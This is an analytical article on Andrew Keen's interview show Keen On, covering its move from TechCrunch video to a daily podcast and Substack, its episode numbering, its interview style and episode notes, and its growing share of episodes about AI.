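# Andrew Keen's Keen On: the history and format of the interview show and its Substack

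## From a TechCrunch video series to a daily podcast and Substack

Keen On is an interview show that the British-American writer Andrew Keen has hosted since 2010. It started as a weekly video series on TechCrunch, a technology news site, and is now a daily podcast with a page for each episode on Substack, a platform for newsletters and podcasts. Most of the guests are authors with a new book. Much of the conversation is about politics and history, and much of the rest is about technology, increasingly artificial intelligence. Keen numbers his episodes and passed 3,000 in the summer of 2026, though the count is less straightforward than it looks.

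Keen comes from north London. He studied history in London and political science at Berkeley, taught at universities in Massachusetts, and in 1995 founded Audiocafe.com, an internet company funded by Intel and SAP that folded in April 2000. He later criticized the web in *The Cult of the Amateur* (2007), arguing that free, user-made sites such as Wikipedia and YouTube could not match the resources of professional media and were undermining the experts who worked there. By then he was interviewing people online for a show called afterTV. In a December 2006 blog post, *Interview with AfterTV*, the technology publisher John Battelle credited Keen with getting him to open up about his career in an audio interview for the show.

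### Weekly video: TechCrunch and Techonomy

TechCrunch opened its online video network, TechCrunch TV, at the end of June 2010. The Next Web's *TechCrunch Launches Its TV Venture* (2010), published on 29 June, a few hours after the launch, listed Keen as the host of a discussion show every Monday. Paul Carr, the network's creative director, called it a "debate show" in the announcement that Adweek's *TechCrunch Launches TechCrunch TV* reprinted. Tubefilter, which covers online video, counted six shows, one daily and five weekly, with about 40 minutes of live programming a day. Most of the hosts were TechCrunch writers, but Keen was one of a few from outside. By 2012, when Keen was promoting his second book, *Digital Vertigo*, the label had changed, and the marketing podcast Six Pixels of Separation's *SPOS #309* introduced Keen On as a video interview programme.

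In the autumn of 2014 Keen moved the show from TechCrunch to Techonomy, a New York media and events company headed by David Kirkpatrick, the author of *The Facebook Effect*. Techonomy, which spelled the series KeenON, announced that the first segment would appear on 5 November. The guest was Walter Isaacson, the biographer of Steve Jobs, who had a new book, *The Innovators*. Keen, who had written short pieces for Techonomy since at least December 2013, became a contributing editor.

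The website of the magazine Worth now hosts Techonomy's old pages. It lists nine KeenON pieces from 5 November 2014 to 23 February 2015, about one every twelve days. Two of them are with Isaacson. At least three guests (the politician David Miliband, the journalist James Surowiecki and Coca-Cola's chief technical officer) had taken part in Techonomy's November conference in California, where Keen had planned to film. The last piece is an interview with Gary Shapiro, head of the trade association that runs the Consumer Electronics Show.

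Neither Worth's list nor the later podcast feed includes an episode dated between February 2015 and January 2019. Keen may have stopped making the show during that time, or he may have published it somewhere that has since removed it.

### The podcast and the Literary Hub years

The podcast's feed on the hosting service Libsyn opens with *Ep:001-Welcome*, released on 6 January 2019. Keen numbered the episodes from one instead of continuing from TechCrunch, and he gave the new series a subject, the worldwide crisis of democracy. An old address for the show in Apple's podcast directory still contains the words "keen-on-democracy". Some early guests came from the Techonomy days. Kirkpatrick talked about Facebook, and Shapiro returned with another book.

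In the same month, Keen began hosting *How to Fix Democracy*, a second series on nearly the same theme. Penguin Random House's *Bertelsmann Foundation Presents "How to Fix Democracy" Video and Podcast Series* describes it as a project of the Bertelsmann Foundation and the educational organisation Humanity in Action, with Keen as interviewer. It is a separate show, so its episodes don't count towards Keen On's total.

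By August 2019 Keen On was also appearing on Literary Hub, a website about books. Grove Atlantic, one of the site's two founders, had published Keen's *How to Fix the Future* the year before. Literary Hub posted one episode a week that autumn, nearly always on a Friday. The subject was shifting from democracy towards capitalism, with guests such as the Marxist economist Richard Wolff and the editor of the libertarian magazine *Reason*. After a winter break, Literary Hub announced a new season on 31 January 2020, with Andrew McAfee on how to fix capitalism. The show seems to have changed its name at about this time. A speaker biography from the University of Texas podcast Race and Democracy introduced Keen as the host of "Keen On Capitalism".

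The pandemic made the show daily. In the middle of March 2020, Keen was still posting on Fridays. In the last full week of the month he released episodes on Monday and Wednesday, and the introduction to Literary Hub's *Liesl Schillinger on What to Read in the Age of Corona* calls Keen On "our new daily podcast", an attempt to make long-term sense of the crisis. He kept up the pace when the emergency eased. Literary Hub posted 16 episodes between 19 August and 8 September 2020, one for nearly every weekday, and did not miss a weekday in the three weeks to 6 May 2021.

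Output peaked later, probably in 2022. Ubook, an audiobook and podcast app, lists 19 episodes as released from 11 to 16 October of that year, about three a day. Keen may have been releasing a backlog, since one of the episodes was about a book from about three years earlier. The rate is still consistent with a calculation below, which estimates that he published nearly two episodes a day from spring 2022 to spring 2024.

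The arrangement with Literary Hub gradually ended. Literary Hub carried twelve episodes from the last days of November to 18 December 2023, then only two in January 2024. The second, on 31 January, is the latest in its archive, though the podcast continued without a pause.

### Substack and Keen On America

The Substack's start date is less certain. Ubook's notes for the October 2022 episodes end with Substack's standard footer and a link to Keen's page there, which suggests he opened it in 2022 or earlier. But he could have moved older episodes to Substack later, which would have added the same footer. The first secure date is May 2024, by which time the Apple Podcasts listing for *Keen On* asked listeners to subscribe to his Substack and promised paying subscribers exclusive material from a "new series Keen On America".

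Keen On America was two months old at the time. According to the episode notes on Ubook, Keen launched it on 16 March 2024, the day after episode 2000, as a set of personal conversations with prominent Americans about their country. The first guest was the historian Adam Hochschild. The series began as a strand within Keen On, which kept its title for the rest of the year.

The whole show then took the strand's name. Its Apple listing was still headed *Keen On* in early January 2025 but *Keen On America* by late February, and no announcement dates the change more precisely. Keen himself was slow to adopt the new name. When he introduced Hochschild's return in late April, he still referred to the "2500th edition of Keen On".

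### How many episodes there are

Enough episodes from March 2024 onwards have known dates that their numbers can be used to track the show's output. The economic historian Robert Skidelsky announced his interview in *Keen On podcast episode 2229* (2024) on 28 October 2024, six days after its date in the podcast feed. The economist Tim Jackson posted his interview, episode 2549, as *Fuck the Patriarchy* (2025) on 30 May 2025. The other dates come from Keen's own listings.

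| Period | Episode numbers | Days | Rise | Rise per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 March to 22 October 2024 | 2000 to 2229 | 221 | 229 | 1.04 |
| 22 October 2024 to about 5 January 2025 | 2229 to 2293 | 75 | 64 | 0.85 |
| About 5 January to about 28 April 2025 | 2293 to 2516 | 113 | 223 | 1.97 |
| About 28 April to 30 May 2025 | 2516 to 2549 | 32 | 33 | 1.03 |
| 30 May 2025 to 8 September 2026 | 2549 to 3028 | 466 | 479 | 1.03 |
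| 8 September to 7 November 2026 | 3028 to 3090 | 60 | 62 | 1.03 |

In every row but one, the show publishes once a day, including weekends, and occasionally twice. The last row, which covers the most recent period, is typical. Keen numbered an episode 3078 on 26 October 2026, exactly on schedule between that row's start and end.

The exception is the start of 2025, when the episode number rose almost twice as fast even though output did not double. Apple's listings show one episode a day in both the first week of January and late April. At that rate, Keen would have gone from 2293 to about 2406 by the end of April, 110 short of the number he actually used. The most likely explanation is a mistake in the hundreds digit. An episode from late February is numbered 2245, which is lower than January's numbers and almost exactly a hundred below what a daily count would have given. By April, when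 Keen On America released an episode on the tariff upheaval as number 2495, the numbers were too high instead, apparently because someone had overcorrected. Keen never fixed the numbering, so all later numbers, including the 2,500th edition he celebrated that spring, are probably about a hundred too high.

It is also somewhat unclear what the numbers count. In early 2026, Keen's standard notes in *Keen On America* included the phrase "nearly 2,800 episodes since the show launched on TechCrunch in 2010". A rough calculation suggests that the count starts in 2019 instead. In October 2026, the directory Pod Engine listed 2,296 episodes of *Keen On*, the oldest from 14 April 2022. Assuming one episode a day, about 940 of those came after episode 2000. That leaves some 1,350 for the 23 months before it, and about 650 numbers for everything earlier than April 2022. A podcast that was weekly for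 its first fourteen months and then ran every weekday would use around 600 of these. That leaves perhaps fifty for the TechCrunch videos, but a weekly series that ran there for four years should have produced about two hundred.

So the number is probably a count of the podcast alone, and the full total since 2010 could be a little higher than Keen's figure even after taking off the skipped hundred. This does depend on Pod Engine's file being complete, and I would not lean on it for more than the general size. (Keen's notes are not precise either. Keen, in *Keen On America*, was still writing "nearly 2,900" in mid-2026 in notes that referred the listener to episode 2928.)

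Podcast apps and directories show still other totals. The tracking site Podstatus listed exactly 2,000 episodes of Keen's *Keen On America* (2026) in May 2026, and a second directory listed the same number at about the same time. Because the show adds an episode every day, its total would not stay at 2,000 by chance. Both sites probably take their data from Apple, whose app may list no more than 2,000 episodes of any show. The app Podbean lists only about 1,000. The totals also differ because Keen has changed hosting services. The 2019 episodes are on Libsyn and the current feed is on Transistor, so an app's total depends on which feed it reads and how far back that feed goes. Keen's own number, though flawed, is at least as good a guide to the show's size as any of these totals.

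Based on that number, Keen describes the show in his notes as "the most prolific intellectual interview show in the history of podcasting". He offers no ranking or rival's total in support, and the claim depends on the word "intellectual", which he does not define. One obvious competitor is the New Books Network, a collection of interviews with authors of mostly academic books. When its founder, Marshall Poe, was a guest on Keen On at the turn of 2025, Keen credited the network in his notes with more than 25,000 podcasts, about eight times Keen's total today. Thousands of hosts made those podcasts, though, while Keen hosts his show alone.

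The claim is plausible if it means one person interviewing writers and thinkers. Keen has recorded more than 3,000 conversations, most of them half an hour to fifty minutes long, which is an extraordinary number for one host, and he has kept up the pace for years. The claim is still unproven, because nobody seems to have counted other hosts' interviews. In the April 2025 episode with Hochschild, Keen told listeners that some people suggested he was mad, and said, "I think I probably am to do so many shows."

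## How an episode is chosen, conducted and published

### The guest

Keen doesn't explain in his notes how he picks guests, but judging by his listings, most episodes of Keen On start from something the guest has just published. Of the eight episodes Keen released from 18 to 25 April 2026, five were book interviews. A sixth was with Peter Wehner of *The Atlantic*, about his latest article, "Hegseth's Unholy War". The other two were weekly conversations with Keith Teare, who publishes the technology newsletter That Was the Week.

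The mix was different a year earlier, when only two of the eight episodes Keen released from 21 to 28 April 2025 centred on new books. Four drew on journalism: columns by Simon Kuper and Jemima Kelly of the *Financial Times*, an essay by the historian David Bell, and an article by Adam Hochschild in the *Washington Post*. Articles let Keen work quickly. He recorded his interview with Kuper on a Monday, about a column from that week, and released it the next day. He seems to have released Kelly's interview the day they recorded it.

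Books are slower, but not by much.

| Book | Published | Episode | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamie Metzl, *The AI Ten Commandments* | 21 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | One day before publication |
| Gal Beckerman, *How to Be a Dissident* | 21 April 2026 | 21 April 2026 | Same day |
| Melvin Patrick Ely, *A Terrible Intimacy* | 14 April 2026 | 24 April 2026 | 10 days |
| Jonn Elledge, *A Brief History of Cities in 32 Inventions* | 13 October 2026 | 26 October 2026 | 13 days |

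Apple lists recent episodes by age in days instead of by date, so the April gaps could be off by a day. Four books are also a small sample, and Keen does return to older ones. He and Hochschild discussed *American Midnight* in 2024 and again in 2025, because they saw its account of repression after the First World War as newly relevant.

Keen was already interviewing authors about their books in the TechCrunch years, before the podcast began. He interviewed Cathy Davidson as the "author of Now You See It", in a series billed as featuring "leading opinion makers from the worlds of technology, media, and policy". The business analyst Brian Solis discussed his new book, *What's the Future of Business*, on TechCrunch TV and then posted Keen's write-up on his own website.

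Authors still share their episodes with their own readers, and their posts are the best evidence of what they and Keen each gain. Skidelsky told his readers that "my interview on my new book" was out and gave them the address of Keen's Substack page. Tim Jackson reposted his episode on *The Care Economy* with the show's own summary, which credits him as one of the "most illustrious rock stars of the sustainability movement". The author gets a long conversation and a flattering description to share with existing readers. Keen also links the book's title in his notes to a publisher's or bookshop's page, and the author sends readers to Keen in return.

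Authors sometimes also return to the show. Elledge had appeared the year before with a history of borders, and Steven Rosenbaum, who discussed *The Future of Truth* in April 2026, returned that autumn. None of this shows how many books an episode sells or how many listeners an author brings. The notes don't always help sales, either. In May 2026 Keen told readers that a new book on American democracy by two guests, Natapoff and Charles, would be free online in six months.

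Keen has also been interviewed as an author. In New Books Network's *Andrew Keen, "How To Fix The Future" (Atlantic Monthly Press, 2018)*, the host introduced his new book as "smart".

### The conversation

Episodes usually have one host and one guest. The most unusual exception is *Episode 2253 Andrew Keen revisits Cult of the Amateur*, which dates from about November 2024, judging by its number. The journalist David Masciotra took over as host and interviewed Keen about his 2007 book. Masciotra called the book prescient. Keen preferred to talk about what it got wrong, such as its dismissal of Google's purchase of YouTube, but they agreed that its warning about the damage to culture and politics still mattered.

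The eight episodes from April 2026 run from 36 to 53 minutes and average 46. Those with Wehner, Ely, Beckerman and the political writer Adrian Wooldridge last more than 50 minutes, while Teare's two last 36 and 42 minutes. The eight from April 2025 are a little shorter, from 32 to 46 minutes. An episode on football that Keen released in June 2026 lasts about an hour.

The TechCrunch segments were probably shorter. No running times have turned up, but Tubefilter's figure of 40 minutes of live programming a day covered the whole network, and on Mondays Keen shared that time with a daily show.

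Keen advertises a confrontational style. The show's standing description says that nobody asks "sharper or more impertinent questions" and that he "cross-examines the world's smartest people". By 2026 the notes to each episode promised "more awkward questions" instead. Readers can check these claims, at least for the first part of each conversation, against the transcripts Keen published with five of the April 2025 episodes.

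Keen opens with "Hello everybody", often followed by the date and the day's headlines. Then he connects the guest to other recent guests, so one guest's argument can become another's first question. Kuper had argued in his column that Americans should move to Europe. The next day Keen asked Kelly what she thought of the column, and the following week he asked Jason Pack, an American podcaster living in London, the same question. Linking episodes this way is an advantage of a daily show, although it assumes that the audience has been keeping up.

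The interview with Kuper best shows how Keen objects. He began by asking whether the column was "Europe's revenge on America". Kuper said no, explaining that he was pro-American by inclination and had married an American. When Kuper claimed that ordinary people live better in Europe, Keen replied that Kuper was hardly ordinary himself and asked whom he meant. Kuper then narrowed his claim, saying that the richest 1 per cent can make more money in America but that, among the other 99 per cent, Europeans live longer and are healthier.

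Kuper also mentioned a European friend in the American South who sometimes stayed indoors for days to avoid Trump supporters. Keen asked where the friend lived, and when Kuper said Georgia, Keen pointed out that Atlanta has plenty of people who dislike Trump and asked, "isn't this a bit exaggerated?" He suggested that some Parisians might avoid leaving the smart part of the city in case they met supporters of Marine Le Pen, the French far-right leader, and asked what the difference was.

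Kuper answered that Americans might be armed, that religion makes them hold their views more fervently, and that Trump's movement is more extreme than the European far right. Keen followed up on the last point by asking about Le Pen, Italy's Giorgia Meloni and the Hungarian government. Kuper conceded that Viktor Orbán's Hungary was a model for Trump but argued that Meloni, who supports Ukraine and NATO, was much more moderate. This is good interviewing, because the story about the friend was weak evidence and Keen's objection drew out a real argument.

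Pack, by contrast, objected to a claim of Keen's. Pack said he had left America partly because he disliked the "aesthetics" of working in Washington. Keen asked why he had chosen that word, then suggested that Trump's people were less mean than they wanted to appear. Pack disagreed, citing stories from colleagues at the National Institutes of Health. Keen said, "I take your point", and restated his own, that authoritarian governments usually hide their cruelty, whereas this one exaggerated it. Pack agreed with that version.

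In other exchanges, Keen teases more than he probes. When Bell listed the many cities that could claim to be a centre of the Enlightenment, Keen asked if it was like a Californian sports day where everyone gets a medal. Bell warned that ten historians would give ten different dates for the movement. "Well, I'm only asking you, so I only want one answer," Keen said, and Bell chose the first decades of the eighteenth century.

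Keen can also be deferential. He introduced Hochschild as one of America's most distinguished historians and let him talk at length about the mass imprisonments and censorship of 1917 to 1921, prompting him at one point with a half-remembered scene from the book. He told Kelly "I strongly agree with you" about comparisons between Trump and Hitler, and later "I couldn't agree more". His rudest question in the five transcripts, whether Trump's staff suffered from "small penis syndrome", was not about a guest.

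"Impertinent" is a fair description of Keen's tone, but "cross-examines" overstates how hard he presses his guests. He asks for definitions, doubts anecdotes and jokes at the guest's expense, then usually accepts a reasonable answer. He can be more persistent when he dislikes a book's premise. The notes to the 2026 interview with Metzl, who wrote his moral code with GPT-5, record a "repeated challenge" from Keen that its principles were platitudes, which Metzl partly conceded.

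### The page

The text Keen publishes with each episode has become more detailed. For an early episode with the technology writer Ben Tarnoff, it contains little more than the title of Tarnoff's book, a short biography and a standard introduction in which Keen promises talk about issues "in the news, right now". For an episode on *Taming Silicon Valley*, by the AI critic Gary Marcus, Keen wrote a paragraph about the book's argument and added biographies of guest and host. By April 2025 he was including five takeaways, each about a sentence long, and sometimes a full transcript.

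The notes were longest in the spring of 2026. Those for Beckerman's episode are typical. They start with a quotation from Beckerman, who says that a fatalist believes things will always get worse, while a pessimist believes only that they probably will, which leaves room to act. A short essay by Keen then explains that Beckerman wrote the book after watching law firms and universities give in to Trump. It describes ten qualities he found in dissidents such as Václav Havel and Alexei Navalny. The "Five Takeaways", each now a full paragraph, come next, followed by a biography and a list of references with links to related episodes. Someone could learn a lot about the book from the notes alone.

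By the autumn Keen had cut this back. *Is That Really a Flying Saucer?* (Keen, 2026), published in September, covers the critic Adam Kirsch's book on belief in aliens with a quotation and an essay, but no takeaways or reading list. The essay includes a question Keen asked in the interview, whether the aliens might already have arrived as artificial intelligence.

Elledge's page from October has a "Further Reading" list instead of the takeaways. The headline of *A History of Cities in 32 Inventions* (Keen, 2026) gives only the subject, and the line below it gives the episode number, 3078, and the guest's name. The page also has the video and a transcript.

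The opening quotation is about the origin of writing, which Elledge calls "a side effect of accountancy". In an essay of a few short paragraphs, Keen first recalls Elledge's earlier visit and notes that the British edition has 31 inventions, one fewer than the American. He then explains the quotation: once ten thousand people live in one place, they need a granary, a record of what is in it and laws to protect it from thieves. Writing began as that record, and literature came much later.

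Keen follows this summary of Elledge's argument with jokes of his own. He gives credit for civilization to "urbane places like Bethnal Green", the part of London where Elledge lives, and names Mick Jagger and John Grisham among the cultural figures who studied accountancy. He doesn't mark where the summary ends and the jokes begin, so readers have to notice the change of tone.

There are four entries under "Further Reading". The first gives the publisher and date. Another explains that the extra American chapter is about the Los Angeles streetcar conspiracy, and that Elledge has published the other cut chapters free on his own Substack. A third lists his previous work. In the last, Keen names a theory that Elledge couldn't recall 17 minutes 20 seconds into the conversation: urban scaling, the finding by Geoffrey West and Luis Bettencourt that a city's productivity grows faster than its population.

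These notes are all paraphrase, so quoting them as the guest's words would be a mistake. The headline on Kuper's episode presents him as celebrating the death of the American dream, but in the transcript he denies any wish for revenge. One of the takeaways gives his reasons for thinking American polarization is worse but omits the objection from Keen that prompted them.

Even direct quotations in the takeaways may not match the transcript word for word. In the takeaways, Kelly is worried by Trump's "utter disregard for the legal system and the kind of lawlessness" of his second term, where the transcript has "the lawlessness". The difference is minor, and the transcript could be wrong, since it also spells Kuper's name "Cooper".

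A heading can mislead more seriously. Ely's book reconstructs daily life between black and white people in Prince Edward County, Virginia, from six criminal trials. The first takeaway is headed "Thirty Years in the County Records", but according to the paragraph below it, Ely spent five or six summers in the archive, plus months of collating and years of writing. The recording, or a transcript checked against it, is a safer source for citing a guest. Pod Engine has transcripts for 1,034 of Keen's episodes, fewer than half of those it lists, so listening may be the only option for the rest.

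### Money and audience

Keen On is free, and Keen says it will stay free. He asks listeners to support the show by subscribing to his Substack, either free or paid. It isn't clear what paid subscribers get. The Elledge page still says they "will soon" have the exclusive material that Keen was already promising in May 2024. The newsletter directory Reletter describes his Substack as having "only free issues".

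Reletter also gives the number of paid subscribers as "tens". If that is right, fewer than a hundred people pay, so subscriptions can't bring in much income for a daily show. But a directory's label is weak evidence, and it doesn't count people who read or listen for free.

There is no good figure for the total audience, since the most important number, downloads across all podcast apps, is missing. Pod Engine reports 88 ratings from American users of Apple Podcasts, averaging 4.1 out of 5, and warns that ratings are not a count of listeners. It also reports 233,833 YouTube views as of September 2025. If those views cover the roughly 1,900 episodes probably in the feed by then, the average is a little over 120 each, but Pod Engine doesn't say which videos it counted. Its data also needs some caution because it lists the show's hosts as "AK and Andrew", apparently counting Keen twice.

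In a 2025 episode of Keen On America, Marshall Poe of the New Books Network argued that it was irrational to start a podcast that year to make money, partly because the market was "beyond glutted". The episode notes mention a company that makes 3,000 AI-generated episodes a week and claims to profit from an episode with just 20 listeners. A person who has to find guests, read their books and record the interviews can't make episodes nearly as cheaply.

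His other reason was copying. Poe compared AI companies to Napster, the music-sharing service of the late 1990s, and said that they take podcasts without permission or payment and sell the content in another form. He admitted that a small network can't detect this and couldn't afford to fight it if it did. Since Poe couldn't say whether anyone had taken his own network's work, this argument is weaker than the one about oversupply. If machine-made shows can keep going with 20 listeners, they will compete for attention and advertising whether or not they copied anyone.

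Poe made an exception for people with motives other than money, and he thought that shows with a trusted human voice might survive on grants or direct support from their audience. Keen seeks direct support by asking for subscriptions. If Reletter's label is anywhere near correct, these appeals haven't raised much, and Keen must have other reasons for recording an interview nearly every day.

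## How much of the show is about artificial intelligence

Artificial intelligence is the main subject of ten of 56 Keen On episodes sampled from June 2024 to June 2026, a little under one in five. It is the main subject of one of 16 episodes from the spring of 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. This is weak evidence of growth because the samples are small, the share varies widely from one sample to the next, and most of the difference comes from a single weekly conversation.

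### What counts as an AI episode

An episode counts as being about AI if AI is its main subject, judging by the title and show notes. If, according to the notes, AI comes up in a conversation about something else, the episode is counted separately as having AI as a thread.

Most episodes are easy to sort. A few aren't:

- Adrian Wooldridge's book is about liberalism. Keen's notes name big tech as the biggest threat to liberal individualism, partly because of its algorithms, but that is one part of a longer argument. It counts as a thread.
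- Joshua Browder runs an AI start-up, DoNotPay, which sells a "robot lawyer". Keen interviewed him about his family and what being American meant to him, so this is also a thread.
- The weekly technology conversation of 22 February 2025 is the hardest case. Keen and Keith Teare talked about AI's effect on coding jobs and on small start-ups, but the title asks whether it is "not hard" to become a billionaire, and the notes also cover the stock market and new billion-dollar companies. It counts as a thread, though someone else could reasonably call it an AI episode.
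- Fred Lunzer's *Sike* is a love story, but one about an AI therapy app, and Keen's notes are mostly about how to write realistic fiction about AI. It counts as an AI episode.

The same rule leaves out the September 2026 interview with Adam Kirsch. Despite Keen's question about AI, its subject is belief in aliens.

### The samples

Each row covers consecutive episodes from one listing, except where the notes below the table say otherwise.

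| Dates | Episodes | AI episodes | Share | AI as a thread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 April to 6 May 2021 | 16 | 1 | 6% | Not known |
| Mid to late June 2024 | 12 | 2 | 17% | 1 |
| Late July 2024 | 6 | 0 | 0% | 1 |
| 15 to 22 February 2025 | 8 | 2 | 25% | 2 |
| About 25 to 28 April 2025 | 4 | 0 | 0% | 1 |
| 19 to 25 April 2026 | 7 | 3 | 43% | 1 |
| 17 May to 2 June 2026 | 19 | 3 | 16% | 4 |
| October and November 2026 | 16 | 0 to 4 | 0–25% | Not known |

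The June 2024 row combines two runs of six episodes, with two episodes missing between them. The last row combines three short runs, from 11 to 13 October, 20 to 26 October and 18 to 23 November. The table has no episodes from 2022 or 2023, so it can't show what happened in the months just before and after ChatGPT appeared.

The 2021 row is based on titles alone. It includes one episode, which Literary Hub titled "Will the AIs Really Be Kind to Us?", but a title is weak evidence of an episode's main subject. The true figure could be zero, or it could be higher than one if AI was the main subject of an episode with a vaguer title. Three complete titles that Literary Hub published from 15 to 17 December 2020 don't mention AI.

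Titles are even less help for autumn 2026, because Keen's headlines had become shorter and more cryptic. Of the 16 episodes in that row, only the one on the history of cities has notes, and it isn't about AI. Another is called "Hyperscale", a word associated with the giant data centres that AI companies use. Two more titles name Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. The one in October asks whether he should be president, and the one in November asks whether anyone needs him. "The Summer the Internet Didn't End" could also be about AI. None of these four episodes is certain to be about AI, so the row gives a range and the totals exclude it.

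The row also leaves out an episode that is plainly about AI. *An AI Communion of Saints* (Keen, 2026), which appeared on 7 November between two of the runs, is an interview with the journalist Sam Kestenbaum about people who use ChatGPT to summon spirits. Adding individual episodes because they are about AI would raise the share.

### Before and after ChatGPT

The share of the show about artificial intelligence rose from 6 per cent in 2021 to 11 per cent in 2024, 17 per cent in 2025 and 23 per cent in the spring of 2026.

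The share doesn't rise steadily across the individual runs. It falls to zero twice after ChatGPT's release, and the two spring 2026 runs, less than a month apart, differ by 27 percentage points. The overall increase also depends heavily on the week of 19 to 25 April 2026, when Keen released a conversation with Teare and interviews with Jamie Metzl and Victoria Hetherington, who have both written books about AI. Without that week, the 2026 figure drops to 16 per cent, slightly below the 2025 figure.

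Starting either run a day earlier would also raise its share of AI episodes. The episode before the April run was another conversation with Teare, which Keen lists as "Let's Just Say It Out Loud: AI Is Not Dangerous", and including it would make the count four out of eight. The longer run, which starts on 17 May, also happens to follow an AI episode, a special edition with Teare and the writer Jonathan Rauch. Including that would raise the share from 16 to 20 per cent.

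Chance could explain the whole difference between 2021 and the later samples. The 16 episodes from 2021 and the 56 later ones include 11 about AI. A random selection of 16 from these 72 would contain one AI episode or none about a quarter of the time. The samples therefore suggest that the share of AI episodes grew, but don't establish it. Distinguishing a true share of 6 per cent from one of 18 per cent with reasonable confidence would take about 120 episodes from each period, or four months of a daily show.

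The 56 episodes here are only about 2 per cent of Pod Engine's list of Keen's episodes, which starts seven months before ChatGPT's release. Someone with the complete feed could sort every episode's title and notes by the same rule to get a much better count and fill the gap in 2022 and 2023.

They would need to use the feed itself, though, because directories can be unreliable. Podchaser's copy of Keen's notes mixes episodes from spring 2024 with some numbered around 1,530, and lists one entry twice. A share calculated from that list wouldn't describe any particular period.

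### Where the AI episodes come from

Most of the later episodes about AI are weekly conversations with Teare. These conversations make up eight of the 56 later episodes, and six of the eight are mainly about AI. Of the other 48 episodes, only four (8 per cent) are mainly about AI, which is close to the 6 per cent in 2021.

Leaving Teare out also makes the comparison fairer. None of the 2021 titles names him, and Literary Hub posted only on weekdays, while the technology conversation now usually comes out at the weekend. If Keen was already making something similar in 2021, the sample probably wouldn't include it.

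Keen's conversations with Teare seem to have turned further towards AI. In the spring of 2024, they spent an episode on an unpopular Apple advertisement for iPads. By June, AI was the subject in both of the weeks sampled. Keen's notes to the first are about whether OpenAI's deals with Microsoft and Apple had "locked up the AI economy", and his notes to the second are about a forecast of superintelligence, machines far more capable than people, by 2027.

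Keen's weekly conversations with Teare weren't always about AI. In April 2025 they discussed "Waymo Democrats", the columnist Thomas Friedman's label for politicians who care more about innovation than culture wars, and AI came up mainly in connection with Google's profits. But all three of Teare's conversations in the 2026 samples are about AI, as are the two just outside them. So are two more from that year: one in February with "Winner-Take-All AI" in its title, and one in March about Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and how America both loves and hates AI.

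The likely reason is that Teare's newsletter follows the week's technology news, so the conversation is mostly about AI whenever the news is. Since Keen On comes out daily, a weekly conversation that was always about AI would by itself make AI the subject of about 14 per cent of episodes.

New books are a smaller and less regular source of AI episodes. Three of the four AI episodes without Teare are about books, by Metzl, Hetherington and Lunzer, and all three ran in the spring of 2026. The fourth is the February 2025 interview with the law professor Gaia Bernstein, who was holding a symposium that day on AI companions for children. Keen told her that "AI was still theory and promise" when she came on the show a couple of years earlier to discuss *Unwired*, her book about addictive technology.

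Other AI books fall outside the table. In about April 2024, Keen interviewed the physician Robert Pearl about *ChatGPT, MD*, which Pearl claims to have written with the chatbot. The week before Bernstein's visit, he interviewed Greg Beato, who had written a book in praise of AI with the investor Reid Hoffman. So the show has featured AI books in each of the last three years. Neither Pearl's book nor Beato's could have appeared in its present form much before ChatGPT, and publishers have presumably commissioned more AI books since. Lunzer started *Sike* as speculation, and Keen notes that ChatGPT had launched by the time Lunzer finished it.

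But Keen also likes to read about many other subjects. From 17 May to 2 June 2026, he released 17 episodes without Teare, and only Lunzer's was about AI. The others included interviews about the American Revolution, vaccine hesitancy, maps, retirement and the crash of 1873.

AI is also a secondary topic in ten of the 56 later episodes and the main subject of another ten, so more than a third of the sample deals with it in some way. The longest run includes four of the episodes with AI as a secondary topic, and three of the four show different connections to it. Soumaya Keynes, whose book is about trade wars, told Keen that AI could hurt Britain by reducing demand for the financial and legal services it exports. Kira Ganga Kieffer linked the rejection of AI to the same anti-modern instinct as vaccine hesitancy. Joe Cunningham, a former Democratic congressman, complained that most of Congress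 is unable to deal with AI.

In the fourth case, Keen raised the subject himself. He ended his interview with Liaquat Ahamed, the historian of the 1873 crash, by asking whether to buy shares in Anthropic and OpenAI when they go public. Ahamed advised being optimistic about the boom but not buying the stock. Keen put that advice at the top of the notes, so anyone who read only the opening quotation would think the episode was about AI.

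AI also comes up in earlier and later interviews on other subjects. In June 2024 Keen connected a history of American labour written for teenagers with the AI revolution they would face at work. In spring 2026 the notes to an interview with Anja Shortland on ransomware referred readers to the episode with Teare in which, according to Keen, the two discussed Anthropic's model Claude Mythos.

It is harder to say whether such threads have become more common. They appear in two of 18 episodes in 2024, three of 12 in 2025 and five of 26 in the spring of 2026, with no clear trend. Keen's notes were also much shorter in 2024 than in spring 2026, so they could easily have omitted a thread from a 2024 interview.

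### AI and technology

Keen On covers AI more than it used to, but it covers technology as a whole less than it did on TechCrunch, where it was about technology nearly every week. No full list of the TechCrunch episodes is available to count, but no later sample has close to that share of technology episodes. The show had already moved away from technology by 2021, when it covered camping, over-parenting and the US Post Office within a week.

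A looser count includes every episode mainly about digital technology or the business of start-ups, whether or not AI is involved. In the 2021 sample, three of the 16 episodes (19 per cent) qualify: the one on AI, one on cyberwar with the journalist Nicole Perlroth, and one on start-ups with the investor Ali Tamaseb. In the later samples, 14 of the 56 episodes (25 per cent) do. Four of those 14 are not mainly about AI: the billionaire and "Waymo Democrats" conversations, an interview about privacy on social media, and one with Eric Ries, the author of *The Lean Startup*, on why good companies go bad.

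The technology share has therefore barely changed, given how small the samples are. The share of technology episodes about AI has grown much more, from one of three in 2021 to ten of 14 later, and six of seven in the spring of 2026. Three episodes are a very small sample for the 2021 figure, but the increase fits what happened to the weekly conversation with Teare. Keen hasn't turned Keen On back into a technology show, but when he covers technology, the subject is now usually AI.

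## How Keen On discusses AI and its risks

Keen mostly discusses AI on Keen On in a weekly conversation with Keith Teare about the technology news and in interviews with individual authors about a book or article. Teare thinks AI is harmless. Most of the authors have worries about AI, though seldom the same ones, and few of them are technologists.

### The weekly argument with Keith Teare

Teare is a British-American entrepreneur and investor who co-founded TechCrunch, the show's first home. Keen has introduced him as the founder and chief executive of SignalRank, a former chairman of a company that invested in start-ups, and the founder of Archimedes Labs, a start-up incubator in Palo Alto. Teare has made his career in new technology companies, so tighter regulation of AI or public hostility towards it could cost him money. Keen discloses these jobs but doesn't mention which AI companies,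 if any, Teare has a stake in. Keen has a connection to the industry too. In 2024 he mentioned in his biography that his wife was a Google vice-president in charge of litigation.

The conversation starts from Teare's editorial in That Was the Week and the articles he chose to go with it, so Teare sets the agenda and Keen reacts.

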